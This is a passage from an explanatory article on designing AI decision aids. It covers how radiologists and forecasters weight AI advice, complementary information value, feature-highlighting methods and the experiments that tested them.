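The 60% comes from raising the odds of 3 to 1 to the power 0.87 and the odds of 1 to 9 to the power 0.26, then multiplying the results to get about 1.47 to 1. An error of this size can change what happens to the patient. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold for a follow-up at 33%. The benchmark judgement of 25% is below that threshold, but a radiologist who put the probability at 60% would order an unnecessary follow-up.

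The selected model fits much better than the other two. Because its AI term ignores the overlap, the good fit is evidence that the radiologists ignored it too. This model also reproduces the harm in the middle of the AI's range, whereas the model in the last row predicts that the AI would help throughout. In about a fifth of the judgements, ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist in the opposite direction from the benchmark.

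The measured underweighting depends on how the analyst models the overlap. Allowing for dependence across abnormalities nearly doubles *b*, from 0.26 to 0.49. In these estimates the overlap does not fully explain the underweighting, since 0.49 is still only half the proper weight. But it would be a mistake to quadruple the AI's influence on the basis of the 0.26 estimate, because people who ignore the overlap would then count the shared evidence twice at full weight.

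### What can distort the estimates

Someone who remembers the AI's output from an earlier reading cannot give an unaided judgement. Agarwal and colleagues tested for this in the four-session version of their experiment. Radiologists moved towards the AI's output when they saw it in the current session, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier one, so a two-week gap seems to have been long enough. A designer who cannot wait that long can ask for the unaided judgement immediately before showing the AI's output. It is then worth having some participants read the cases twice without the AI, to measure the effect of a second look.

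People do not give exactly the same answer to the same case twice, and this measurement error in the unaided judgements makes *d* look too small. It can also make *b* look too large, because the AI's output is correlated with what the person saw, so part of the effect of what they saw is attributed to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues corrected for this with instrumental variables, using other radiologists' readings of the same patient to predict each radiologist's own signal. Those readings reflect what is visible in the image but not the individual radiologist's random errors. The correction changed the size of the estimates but not the conclusions.

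Extreme answers cause a separate problem, because probabilities of 0 and 100% have infinite log-odds. Agarwal and colleagues treated everything below 5% as 5% and everything above 95% as 95%. In a task where most events are rare, those limits would erase differences that matter, so a designer would need different ones.

**Overconfidence in the unaided judgement.** Suppose a radiologist reports a 90% probability of an abnormality when the evidence supports only 75%, and makes the same mistake when the AI is present. If the analyst treats the 90% as an accurate measure of the evidence, *d* equals 1 and the results don't show the overconfidence. The analyst can correct for this by recalibrating the reports, replacing each reported probability with the share of cases given that probability in which the abnormality was present.

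Recalibration changed the radiologists' weights considerably. The model that omits the overlap now gave a *b* of 0.59 and a *d* of 0.62, and the model with dependence across abnormalities gave 1.01 and 0.89. The tests still favoured the model that omits the overlap, although it fitted much worse than before. These results support the finding that radiologists neglected the overlap. They give less support to the finding of automation neglect, because the radiologists discounted the AI's evidence (0.59) hardly more than their own (0.62). A designer should therefore run this recalibration check before basing a display on a low *b*.

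**The reference answer is disputed.** Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test. Doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, so medical records give answers only for a selected group. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read every case with its clinical history, and counted an abnormality as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues state explicitly in a newer version of the paper, dated August 2026, that "accuracy" means agreement with this panel and not with an unobserved truth.

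The choice of reference strongly affects some results. When the average reading of the other participants replaced the panel as the reference, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of the radiologists, or 48% if those participants had not seen the clinical history. Yet both averages agreed with the panel on about 89% of cases. A claim that an AI beats most professionals can therefore depend on which reference is used for the remaining 11%.

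The gain from the clinical history disappeared when the reference came from participants who had not seen the history, and also when the analysis left out cases on which the panel was unsure. The finding that the AI brought no large average gain was more robust, with estimates ranging from a slight improvement to a slight deterioration. A designer whose task has no certain answers should repeat the analysis with a second reference and rely only on findings that hold with both. The problem is much smaller in tasks such as demand forecasting, where the outcome of every case eventually becomes known.

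The weights describe how these radiologists used CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019. A more accurate classifier would give fewer probabilities in the middle of the range, where the harm occurred, but underweighting its predictions would waste more information. The net effect is hard to predict, so a designer should measure the weights again after a major change to the AI.

The method also requires that the analyst be able to calculate how strong the AI's output is as evidence. Moehring told Krass that generative AI has no natural Bayesian benchmark of this kind. An analyst could still count how often a chatbot's final answers are correct, but it is much less clear how much a paragraph of its reasoning should change someone's judgement.

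### Assigning cases instead of combining judgements

If people combine the signals badly enough, it may be better not to have them combine the signals at all. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's output to calculate who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed abnormality.

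For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should work without the AI. This is because the AI improved radiologists' judgements when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but the AI alone did better still. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. The assignment with the fewest costly errors also saved about $5 of radiologist time per patient compared with sending every patient to an unaided radiologist.

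The answer would be different for radiologists who followed the Bayesian benchmark. They should always see the AI's prediction, because they could only gain from it. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone to save the radiologist's time, and a radiologist using the AI would decide the rest. The case for having radiologists and the AI decide cases separately therefore depends on the radiologists' measured errors, and a display that corrected those errors would weaken it.

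The calculation considers only one abnormality at a time, whereas a radiologist reads the whole image. It also assumes that people would behave as they did in the experiment, where the AI's output did not determine which patients they saw. A radiologist who receives only the cases that the AI found difficult may expect more disease or read them more carefully.

### Weights on two advisers

Some people now receive advice from two AI systems, such as their employer's forecasting software and a personal assistant. A single weight on advice cannot describe their response, because a forecast that moves towards one adviser may really be following the other. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* handles this with three weights that add up to 1, none of them negative:

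*final estimate = w₀ × first estimate + w₁ × enterprise AI's advice + w₂ × personal AI's advice*

In the experiment, 69 participants played city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After their first forecast they saw both recommendations, which the researchers had fixed in advance, so neither came from a live AI system. The weights that best fitted the 138 final forecasts were 0.35 on the participant's own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. A hospital planner with these weights who expected 200 admissions and saw forecasts of 260 from the enterprise AI and 240 from the personal AI would settle on about 233.

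An analyst can separate the two advice weights only if the advisers' distances from the first estimate vary independently enough across cases. In the planner's case, the personal AI's forecast lies two thirds of the way from the first estimate to the enterprise AI's. If that were true in every case, a weight of 0.3 on the personal AI would have the same effect as a weight of 0.2 on the enterprise AI, and the analyst could not tell them apart however much data there was.

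Fitting one weight and averaging the ratios can rank the advisers differently. When participants saw only one adviser, the enterprise AI had the highest weight of the three by fitting (0.65) and the lowest by averaging. Fitting gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first estimate, so the difference suggests that participants moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when the gap was large. Designers should use the fitted weight if they are concerned about large disagreements and the average if they are interested in the typical user.

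None of these figures shows whether people underweighted either adviser. To find the best weights, the analyst can run the same regression with the true outcome in place of the final estimate, which also accounts for any errors the advisers share. This requires many different outcomes, but all 69 participants saw the same two tasks in this part of the experiment. The analyst can therefore use its data to estimate the weights participants gave the advice, but not the best weights.

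For probabilities, adding a second AI means adding a third term, with its own weight, to the log-odds equation. This term is what the second AI's output adds to the person's own signal and the first AI's output combined.

Weights estimated from displayed advice also don't account for people who never look at it. In ten later rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. Even with the shortest code, four characters long, they saw the recommendation only 51% of the time, and 20 of the 69 never saw it. If a display puts the AI's prediction behind a click, the designer should record how often people open it as well as how much weight they give it.

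## Calculating which information would improve decisions most

Correcting the weight people give a signal is useful only if it would improve some of their decisions. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 2% when the Bayesian benchmark is 8%. The radiologist has neglected some evidence, but few doctors would order a follow-up at either probability, so the neglect would rarely affect the decision. Screen space and users' time are limited, so a designer needs to find the signals whose neglect does the most harm to decisions.

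Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, show how to calculate how much a signal could improve on a person's existing decisions. They compare the best results anyone could get from those decisions alone with the best they could get from the decisions plus the signal. The difference is the signal's *complementary information value*.

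### An example with umbrellas

The calculation starts from the payoff of each outcome. In an example from Guo and colleagues, someone decides whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet without one loses 100 points, carrying one on a dry day loses 50, and the other two outcomes lose none. The rule for a follow-up on an X-ray also applies here, so taking the umbrella is better when the odds of rain exceed 50 to 100, a probability above one third.

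The next quantity, *R*, is the best average payoff someone could get after seeing a signal, if they knew how often rain follows it and always chose the better action. Suppose it rains on 30 days in 100. With no signal, the best policy is never to take an umbrella, so *R* is −30 points a day.

The example now includes a person who looks at the sky each morning and says "rain" on 40 of the 100 days, of which 24 turn out wet, and "dry" on the other 60, of which 6 turn out wet. The best strategy based on these statements is to take the umbrella when the person says "rain" and leave it when they say "dry". This loses 800 points for 16 needless trips with the umbrella and 600 for 6 soakings, a total of 1,400 points over 100 days, so *R* is −14.

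Finally, suppose an AI system flags 8 of the 60 "dry" days, and it rains on 5 of those 8. That is 62.5%, well above one third, so the best action on flagged days is to take the umbrella after all:

| Person's statement | AI flag | Days | Wet days | Best action | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain" | No | 40 | 24 | Take umbrella | −800 |
| "Dry" | No | 52 | 1 | Leave it | −100 |
| "Dry" | Yes | 8 | 5 | Take umbrella | −150 |

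The total is now −1,050 points, or −10.5 a day. The flag's value follows from the definition:

*complementary information value = R(decisions and signal) − R(decisions) = −10.5 − (−14) = 3.5*

A signal can predict the outcome well and still have no complementary value. Suppose a different flag marks 20 of the "dry" days, and 5 of them are wet. Rain is ten times as common on flagged "dry" days as on unflagged ones (25% against 2.5%). But 25% is below the one-third threshold for carrying an umbrella, so it is still best to leave the umbrella at home, and the flag adds nothing. For someone who minds carrying an umbrella only half as much, the threshold falls to 20%, and the same flag is worth 1.25 points a day. The value of a signal therefore depends on the consequences of each action as well as on the statistics.

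An accurate AI can also be useless to a particular person. If the AI predicted rain on exactly the days when the person does, it would be right 78% of the time but add no information. The flag is useful even though it would be right only 72% of the time if read alone as a forecast of rain on flagged days and dry weather on all others. Amin and colleagues similarly point out that buying a better model may hardly improve people's assisted decisions if its extra accuracy comes from cases that people already judge correctly.

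Amin and colleagues measure an AI's value relative to everything the person knows, while Guo and colleagues measure it relative to what the person's decisions reveal. The difference matters for finding neglected evidence. For example, dark clouds that a person sees but disregards add nothing to what the person knows, but using them could improve the person's decisions considerably. Guo and colleagues reason that any information people use must eventually show up as variation in their decisions, so a signal with high complementary value is one that people either lack or fail to use.

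*R* measures the information in a person's decisions, not how well the person did. Someone who says "rain" on the right days but always leaves the umbrella at home loses 30 points a day, yet *R* for their statements is −14. Mistakes of this kind, such as acting at the wrong threshold or being overconfident, need a remedy other than new evidence on the screen.

### Estimating the value from past cases

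Real tasks do not come with a table of frequencies, so the designer has to estimate them:

1. Collect past cases that include the person's decision, the candidate signal and the true outcome.
2. Fit one statistical model that predicts the outcome from the decision alone, and another that predicts it from the decision and the signal together.
3. For each case, use each model's probabilities to choose the action with the best expected payoff.
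4. Score both choices against what actually happened, and average the difference over all cases.

Unlike the regression for the weights *b* and *d*, this procedure does not need judgements that people made with the AI's help. A designer can run it on an organisation's records before building anything, and can test a feature of the case or a colleague's opinion in the same way as an AI's prediction.

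The designer should score the models on cases that were not used to fit them. Otherwise, chance patterns will make useless signals look valuable. The models' probabilities must also be well calibrated, because step 3 treats them as the truth. Guo and colleagues prove that poor calibration can make the estimate too low by at most twice the average calibration error times the range of the payoffs. On the umbrella scale, which runs from −100 to 0, an average error of 2.6 percentage points could make the estimate up to 5.2 points too low, which is more than the useful flag is worth. The estimate also depends on the choice of model. On the same chest X-ray data, three standard methods estimated the total value of the available signals at 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108.

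Yes-or-no decisions can make a signal look more valuable than it is. The person in the umbrella example may have had doubts on exactly the 8 days that the AI flagged, but said "dry" because rain seemed slightly less likely than not. Those doubts don't show up in a yes-or-no answer, so the calculation counts the flag as new information even if it only repeats what the person already knew. Asking people for probabilities avoids most of this problem.

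Some signals are valuable only in combination. Suppose someone has to guess whether two hidden coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer. A designer who tests signals one at a time would discard both. Guo and colleagues suggest using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages each signal's contribution over every order in which the signals could be added.

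When nobody can say exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, the designer can repeat the calculation for every threshold at which someone might act. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is the better choice whatever the payoffs are.

### Deepfakes and chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues tried the method on data from an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people watched videos and estimated the probability that each was a deepfake. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. An answer scored 1 minus its squared error, so someone who always answered 50% would score 0.75. Guo and colleagues expressed each source's value as a share of the improvement over 0.75 that was possible with all the available information.

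The AI's predictions contained about 65% of this value, people's first answers about 15%, and their revised answers about 30%. Guo and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI without processing the rest of the evidence. That can only be part of the explanation, because people who copied the AI would have reached 65%, whereas the revised answers were missing more than half of the information in the AI's predictions.

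The data also included labels for seven features of each video, such as blurriness, darkness and whether a face flickered. Flicker had more complementary value for people's answers than for the AI's predictions, so people were making too little use of it. The opposite was true of the presence of a person with dark skin, which people's answers already reflected more than the AI's predictions did. Seeing the AI's estimate hardly changed these results, apart from slightly improving people's use of flicker. A designer might therefore draw attention to flickering faces, although the experiment did not test whether that would help.

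The chest X-ray demonstration used records from a Boston hospital. The outcome was whether blood tests indicated a heart problem, a more objective measure than the expert panel used in the radiology experiment. Guo and colleagues trained five image models to predict the test results and compared the models with the radiologists' written reports. Every model added at least 20% of the total possible value to what the reports contained, and the reports also added value to every model. One model was the most informative at every threshold, even though the five hardly differed in accuracy.

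The 20% figure probably overstates what the models could add for a working radiologist. A simple program reduced each report to a list of findings marked positive, negative or uncertain, so some of the apparent value may be information the radiologists wrote down and the program discarded. The radiologists were also describing an image, not predicting a blood test result.

### How much of the value people obtain

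Complementary information value is an upper limit, and people may get much less. Guo and colleagues checked this with data on 1,088 people who answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, giving their confidence before and after seeing an AI's. The last column of the table divides the actual improvement by the complementary value:

| Task | Complementary value of the AI | Actual reduction in squared error | Share obtained |
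|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

Guo and colleagues say that the complementary value predicted the improvement. The two matched only loosely, because people gained more than twice as much from the AI in the cities task as in the census task, although its complementary value was lower in the cities task. Four tasks are too few to show whether the measure ranks AI systems reliably.

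One reason for the gap is that *R*, like the Bayesian benchmark, assumes the decision-maker knows how reliable each signal is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied decision-makers who do not know this. They found that if the AI tends to be wrong where the person is right and vice versa, the person can still follow a strategy that guarantees an improvement. A designer choosing between two AI systems of equal complementary value therefore has a reason to prefer the one whose errors are negatively correlated with people's errors.

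### Marking features in a particular case

The value of a signal varies from case to case. In the umbrella example, the AI's flag is worth an average of 3.5 points a day. On a flagged day, it reduces the expected loss from 62.5 points to 18.75, a gain of 43.75, and on other days it gains nothing. Guo and colleagues call a signal's value in a single case the instance-level information value (ILIV).

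*ILIV-SHAP* adapts *SHAP*, a popular method of explaining an AI's prediction by dividing it among the features of the case. SHAP calculates what the AI would predict on average if it had only some of the features, and gives each feature a score equal to the average change in the prediction when that feature is added. ILIV-SHAP follows the same procedure but divides the complementary value of the prediction instead of the prediction itself. A feature gets a high score if the AI's use of it adds something that people's own decisions lack.

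Suppose an AI estimates the price of a house from the size of its garage and the quality of its materials. People already price garages well but misjudge materials. With invented numbers, and the complementary value in dollars of a bonus for accuracy, the calculation might start from these figures:

| Features available to the AI | Predicted price | Complementary value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $180,000 | $0.00 |
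| Garage only | $198,000 | $0.04 |
| Materials only | $174,000 | $0.30 |
| Both | $192,000 | $0.40 |

The garage raises the prediction by $18,000 whether the AI has the materials or not, so its SHAP score is +$18,000. The materials score −$6,000, so SHAP gives the garage three times as much importance. Under ILIV-SHAP, the garage contributes $0.04 when added first and $0.10 when added second, an average of $0.07. The materials contribute $0.30 when added first and $0.36 when added second, an average of $0.33. A display based on ILIV-SHAP would highlight the materials, because that is where the AI can correct people.

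ILIV-SHAP requires data on what people decide without the AI, and the scores describe those people as a group, so an estate agent who knows a lot about building materials would see the same marks as everyone else. The scores also don't show whether a user should raise or lower their estimate, so Guo and colleagues displayed ordinary SHAP values next to the marks.

### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues tested the marks in a preregistered experiment with 421 people in the United States. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Four of the features, such as construction year and number of fireplaces, had clear names. The researchers labelled the other two, remodelling year and the rating of the materials and finish, "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that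 participants could not interpret them.

Half of the experiment used an AI trained on all six features, and the other half used one trained on the four clear ones. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two equally accurate, and both had an average error of just over 14% of the sale price. Their complementary value, measured as the possible reduction in error, was 4.61 percentage points for the six-feature AI but only 2.00 for the four-feature AI.

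Participants saw the prediction alone, with SHAP values, or with both SHAP values and ILIV-SHAP marks. In the last condition, the screen ranked the features by ILIV-SHAP score and highlighted those that could raise a participant's bonus by at least 25 cents. Feature Y ranked first on one of these screens, although it had lowered the predicted price by only $6,200, less than half as much as the number of fireplaces did.

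The table shows by how many percentage points the average error fell between the first and second estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complementary AI | 5.96 (5.50–6.42) | 5.88 (5.47–6.28) | 6.94 (6.50–7.38) |
| Less complementary AI | 6.33 (5.90–6.76) | 6.22 (5.71–6.72) | 5.31 (4.80–5.83) |

With the more complementary AI, the marks increased the reduction by about one point compared with either alternative, and both differences were statistically significant. SHAP values alone did not help. The typical distance between people's final estimates and the AI's predictions was about the same as without an explanation, so the marks did not work by making people copy the AI.

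The marks seem to have hurt performance with the less complementary AI. Participants who saw them improved by about one point less than the other two groups, a loss as large as the gain with the more complementary AI. Guo and colleagues did not report a test of this loss, but applying their test to the published standard deviations and sample sizes gives p-values of about 0.003 against no explanation and 0.012 against SHAP, before correction for multiple comparisons. The test treats each participant's 12 estimates as independent, which makes both the gain and the loss look more certain than they are.

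It is unclear why the marks hurt. The AI in this condition used only features that participants could read for themselves, so a highlight on the year of construction, with a note that the model had gained significant complementary information from it, may have led people to adjust for something they had already taken into account. Whatever the cause, a designer should calculate the complementary value before adding marks and leave them out if it is low, even if the display already limits how many features it marks.

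The experiment provides little evidence that choosing the more complementary AI is enough to improve decisions. Across all three conditions, the error fell by 6.24 points with the more complementary AI and 5.96 with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.555). Without marks, people did slightly better with the less complementary AI, and the extra information from the more complementary one was useful only when the display pointed to it.

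A more serious limitation is that the researchers built the complementarity into the task by giving the AI two features that nobody else could understand. The marks could therefore only suggest that the AI had something to add, not help participants reason better about Feature Y. A radiologist or recruiter can usually interpret every feature on the screen, so the AI's advantage is likely to be smaller and harder to locate. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call for tests in real workflows.

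### Finding missing information in text

Much of the evidence in medicine, law and content moderation is written text, which has no fixed list of features to mark. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a text alongside an existing recommendation and list only the findings that the recommendation had missed. Training rewarded the model in proportion to the complementary value of its findings, but only if they appeared in the text, which discouraged it from inventing them.

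They tested the system with 232 people who judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of a large and varied group of annotators. Participants always saw a recommendation based on the views of one demographic group within it, sometimes with further help:

| Further help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Findings chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
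| Findings chosen to complement the recommendation | 60.9% |
| A direct prediction of the correct answer | 48.2% |

The direct predictions contained at least as much useful information as the complementary findings, yet they did not help. The researchers suggest that people need information in a form they can interpret. This fits Yaniv's explanation of why people discount advice, because a bare prediction gives no reasons. The result also means that designers should not choose what to display by complementary value alone.

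A cardiologist and an internist reviewed the system's findings for a total of six patients with possible heart problems. They mostly agreed with the findings, but the cardiologist noticed that the system had missed one patient's history of heart disease. The method also filters out rare findings because there is too little data to estimate their value. A rare finding can be the most important one in a medical report, so this kind of display should not replace the full text.

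### Tips that target the gap between human and best play

Complementary information value applies to decisions that stand alone, but in many jobs each decision affects the next. A worker in such a job may have all the relevant information and still not know a good strategy. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) developed a way to find the single piece of advice that would help most. They tested it in a computer game where the player runs a kitchen, assigning the chopping, cooking and plating of four burgers to a chef, a sous-chef and a server who work at different speeds.

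The method starts with records of how people play without advice. For every situation in the game, an algorithm calculates the best final result still achievable after each possible action. It then tests simple rules of the form "in this situation, do that" by replacing the recorded actions with the recommended ones wherever each rule applies and adding up the improvement. The rule with the largest total becomes the tip. This calculation assumes that following the tip does not greatly change which situations the player meets later. Bastani and colleagues defend this approximation in an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021).

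In the harder version of the game, the chef leaves after two rounds. The 1,011 participants then played four more rounds with one of three tips or none:

| Source of the tip | Tip | Result in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | "Server should cook twice" | 19% played perfectly |
| Earlier players' most popular choice | "Server should cook once" | Under 1% played perfectly, but average times beat those without a tip |
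| The most frequent differences from perfect play | "Sous-chef should plate twice" | Under 1% played perfectly, and average times were worse than without a tip |

The tip about plating was correct but still did harm. In perfect play the sous-chef plates twice, but by then it is too late to fix the bottleneck, which is cooking. Participants struggled to fit the advice into the rest of their strategy. Those given the tip about cooking often worked out the plating for themselves, but the reverse did not happen. A designer who just lists the points where users most often differ from an expert could make the same mistake.

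The tip from earlier players had low complementary value. Participants without a tip followed it about as often as those who saw it, so it mostly told people to do what they would have done anyway. It was also the advice they liked best. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, report that 83–88% of participants followed it, compared with 24–48% for the algorithm's tip. Advice that corrects a common mistake will often look wrong to people who make it, and here the algorithm's tip had the server cook, although the server was known to be slow at cooking.

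Bastani and colleagues ran a follow-up with 1,496 people to see whether incentives would help. Paying participants to follow the algorithm's tip, or telling them that successful players had followed it, made more of them comply. But the researchers warn that compliance alone may not improve performance, because a player who has the server cook twice still has to reorganise everything else around it.

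Unlike complementary information value, the tips method also requires someone to know the best play, which is possible in a small game but not in most workplaces. Bastani and colleagues suggest using the records of the best workers instead, but then the tips can only be as good as those workers.

Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from 247 participants who had received the algorithm's tip. Many said that the tip was counterintuitive, that they could not see how to apply it, or that it had made their first attempt worse. Some who had ignored it returned to it when their own strategy stopped working. One participant had the server cook once in each of the first two rounds after the chef left and took 38 steps both times, then tried having the server cook twice and finished the last round in 34 steps, the fewest possible.

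## Choosing how much to highlight, and what highlighting costs

Once designers know which features people neglect, they have to decide how many to mark and whether to mark the same ones in every case. A fixed list is easier to build and explain. Marks that change from case to case can show what is unusual about a particular patient or house, but readers may wonder why the system marked those features and not others.

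### What readers infer from a selection

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models this choice mathematically. An algorithm has access to all the features of a case and reveals at most *k* of them. The reader knows how common each value is and which values tend to occur together, estimates the missing features and then decides. The algorithm is designed to make that decision as accurate as possible, which is also the reader's goal, so the model includes no incentive to mislead. Because the reader cannot see the unrevealed features, the model fits a short summary better than a full record with some items highlighted.

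A *naive* reader takes what the display reveals at face value, while a *sophisticated* reader knows the algorithm's rule and also draws conclusions from what it left out. For example, suppose a house may have a shed worth $1,000, an extension worth $99,000, both or neither. All four combinations are equally common, and the display has room for one feature. Under a rule adapted from an example by Guo and Spiess, if the house has exactly one of the two, the algorithm reveals whether it has a shed. If the house has both or neither, the algorithm reveals whether it has an extension.

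A sophisticated reader who sees "no shed" knows that the house must have the extension, and can work out the exact value of every other house in a similar way. A naive reader learns nothing about the extension from "no shed", so they value it at its average of $49,500 and are wrong by that amount. This happens with half of the houses. If the display always revealed the extension, both readers would be wrong by $500 every time.

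Guo and Spiess show that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can be worse for naive ones by any amount, and that a rule designed for naive readers can fall just as far short of what sophisticated readers could achieve. But a sophisticated reader with an accurate picture of the world does at least as well on average as a naive one who sees the same display, so designing for naive readers is safer when the designer doesn't know which kind will use the system. Many people are probably closer to the naive type, like the participants in Enke's experiment who averaged only the draws they could see.

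There is also a computational reason to design for naive readers. A sophisticated reader interprets a revealed feature by considering all the cases in which the algorithm would reveal it. Changing the selection for one house changes what that reader infers from the same selection for other houses, so the algorithm cannot choose what to reveal for each house separately. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even if every feature is yes-or-no and the display can reveal only one. This means no known method solves every large problem of this kind in a practical amount of time.

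For a naive reader, a revealed value means the same thing whatever the algorithm does elsewhere. The algorithm can take each case separately, work out what the reader would conclude from every permitted selection, and pick the best. With 43 features and at most three places on the display, that means 13,288 selections per case. With ten places there are more than 1.9 billion, so Guo and Spiess use a shortcut, the *greedy* method:

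1. Start with nothing revealed.
2. For each remaining feature, calculate how much revealing it would reduce a naive reader's error in this case.
3. Reveal the feature with the largest reduction, update the reader's beliefs and go back to step 2.
4. Stop after *k* features, or earlier if no remaining feature would reduce the error.

If the features are independent yes-or-no facts and the reader has to reconstruct all of them, the greedy method picks the most surprising values. Suppose 95% of homes have central heating and half have a garage. A reader who sees neither fact has a squared error of 0.25 on the garage, whether or not the house has one. The squared error on the heating is 0.0025 if the house has it and 0.9025 if it doesn't. The greedy method therefore reveals the heating when it is missing and the garage otherwise. A fixed list has to use the average error, which is 0.25 for the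 garage and 0.0475 for the heating, so it would always show the garage, even when the heating is missing.

Step 4 matters when features are related. Suppose a third of homes have damp, a third have subsidence and the rest have neither. If a home has neither, telling a naive reader that there is no damp raises their estimated chance of subsidence from one third to one half. Their total squared error across both features rises from 0.22 to 0.25, so the display should reveal nothing.

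### The housing simulation

Guo and Spiess tried the methods on 1,521 owner-occupied homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area, using data from the American Housing Survey. Formulas took the place of human readers. They were given the averages and correlations of 44 characteristics and updated their estimates without arithmetical mistakes. They estimated the price and the other characteristics, with equal weight on each half of the task. The display could reveal anything except the price. In the table, a reader who sees nothing has a loss of 1, and lower is better.

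| Features revealed | Best fixed list tested | Most surprising values in each home | Greedy choice for each home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing ten features separately for each home cut the loss by 58% compared with a fixed list of ten, and gave a lower loss than showing all 43. When Guo and Spiess let the greedy method reveal up to 43 features but stop early, it revealed a median of 25 and the loss fell to 0.13. They explain that weakly related features can add noise to the reader's estimate of the price.

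A designer should not expect gains of this size, because the greedy method uses the true price of the home, which neither the reader nor a real display would know. It uses the price in step 2 to calculate the reader's actual error. If a home is worth more than its features suggest, the method can reveal the features that point to a high price and withhold those that point to a low one. The rule that chooses the most surprising values does not need the price, but it did worse than the best fixed list at every length tested. The simulation therefore does not show that a usable case-specific method would beat a good fixed list.

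The comparison between fixed lists is easier to apply. One list ranked features by how much each would help on its own. Its first five were all measures of size, such as the number of rooms and bathrooms, and gave a loss of 0.63. For another list, each feature was chosen in light of those already on it. That list began with size, building type and ownership of the land, and its first five features gave a loss of 0.47. A designer who has room to highlight five features should check that they don't all convey the same fact.

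With three features chosen by the greedy method, simulated sophisticated readers did slightly worse than naive ones on the real homes (0.26 against 0.25, where lower is better), but better on artificial homes drawn from their own model of the market (0.23 against 0.27). Drawing inferences from which features were selected seems to help only if the reader's model of the world is accurate.

### What marks do to real readers

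Experiments with people give some support to marking unusual values. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same features and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which showed how much each feature added to the price. A few apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced these far too high. Participants who saw the formula were less likely to correct the mistake.

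In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note saying that these apartments were unusual, and for them the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula had overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd combination of rooms. However, the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual. A system in real use would have to detect such cases itself, and would sometimes flag harmless ones.

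Doctors may also respond more to what is unusual. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 25 doctors training in intensive care think aloud while planning treatment for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One display listed the features that distinguished the patient from similar patients and those they had in common. The unusual features prompted doctors to check the record again, while the shared ones had no visible influence.

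For one patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked for other signs of heart trouble, concluded that the disease had resolved and felt able to give more fluids. None of the six doctors who worked without AI gave this patient more than a litre. The flag led these four doctors to give more fluids rather than less because it prompted them to check whether the disease was still a problem, which they might not otherwise have done. It is unknown whether the patient would have done better with more fluids.

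Merely mentioning an option can influence people too. For another patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, but not every display recommended them. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered diuretics. These are small numbers from a qualitative study, but they suggest that designers should count every treatment named on the screen as highlighted.

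Highlights that only support the AI's answer seem to have less effect. In *AI Knows Best*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI's verdict, which was right in 80% of cases, appeared alone, with highlights on the phrases that met the standard for good praise, with written reasons, or with both.

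Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and no group reached the AI's 80%. Written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. When the AI was wrong, tutors answered wrongly in 66% of cases with the verdict alone, 65% with highlights and 75% with written reasons. These were hard cases, as tutors got 52% of them wrong without any AI. Highlights had no significant effect on how far people followed the AI, but people took 11 to 13 seconds per case with them, compared with 6 or 7 for the verdict alone. A designer can detect this delay by timing users, and should drop highlights that add time without improving decisions.

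### Evidence that people missed and evidence that they read differently

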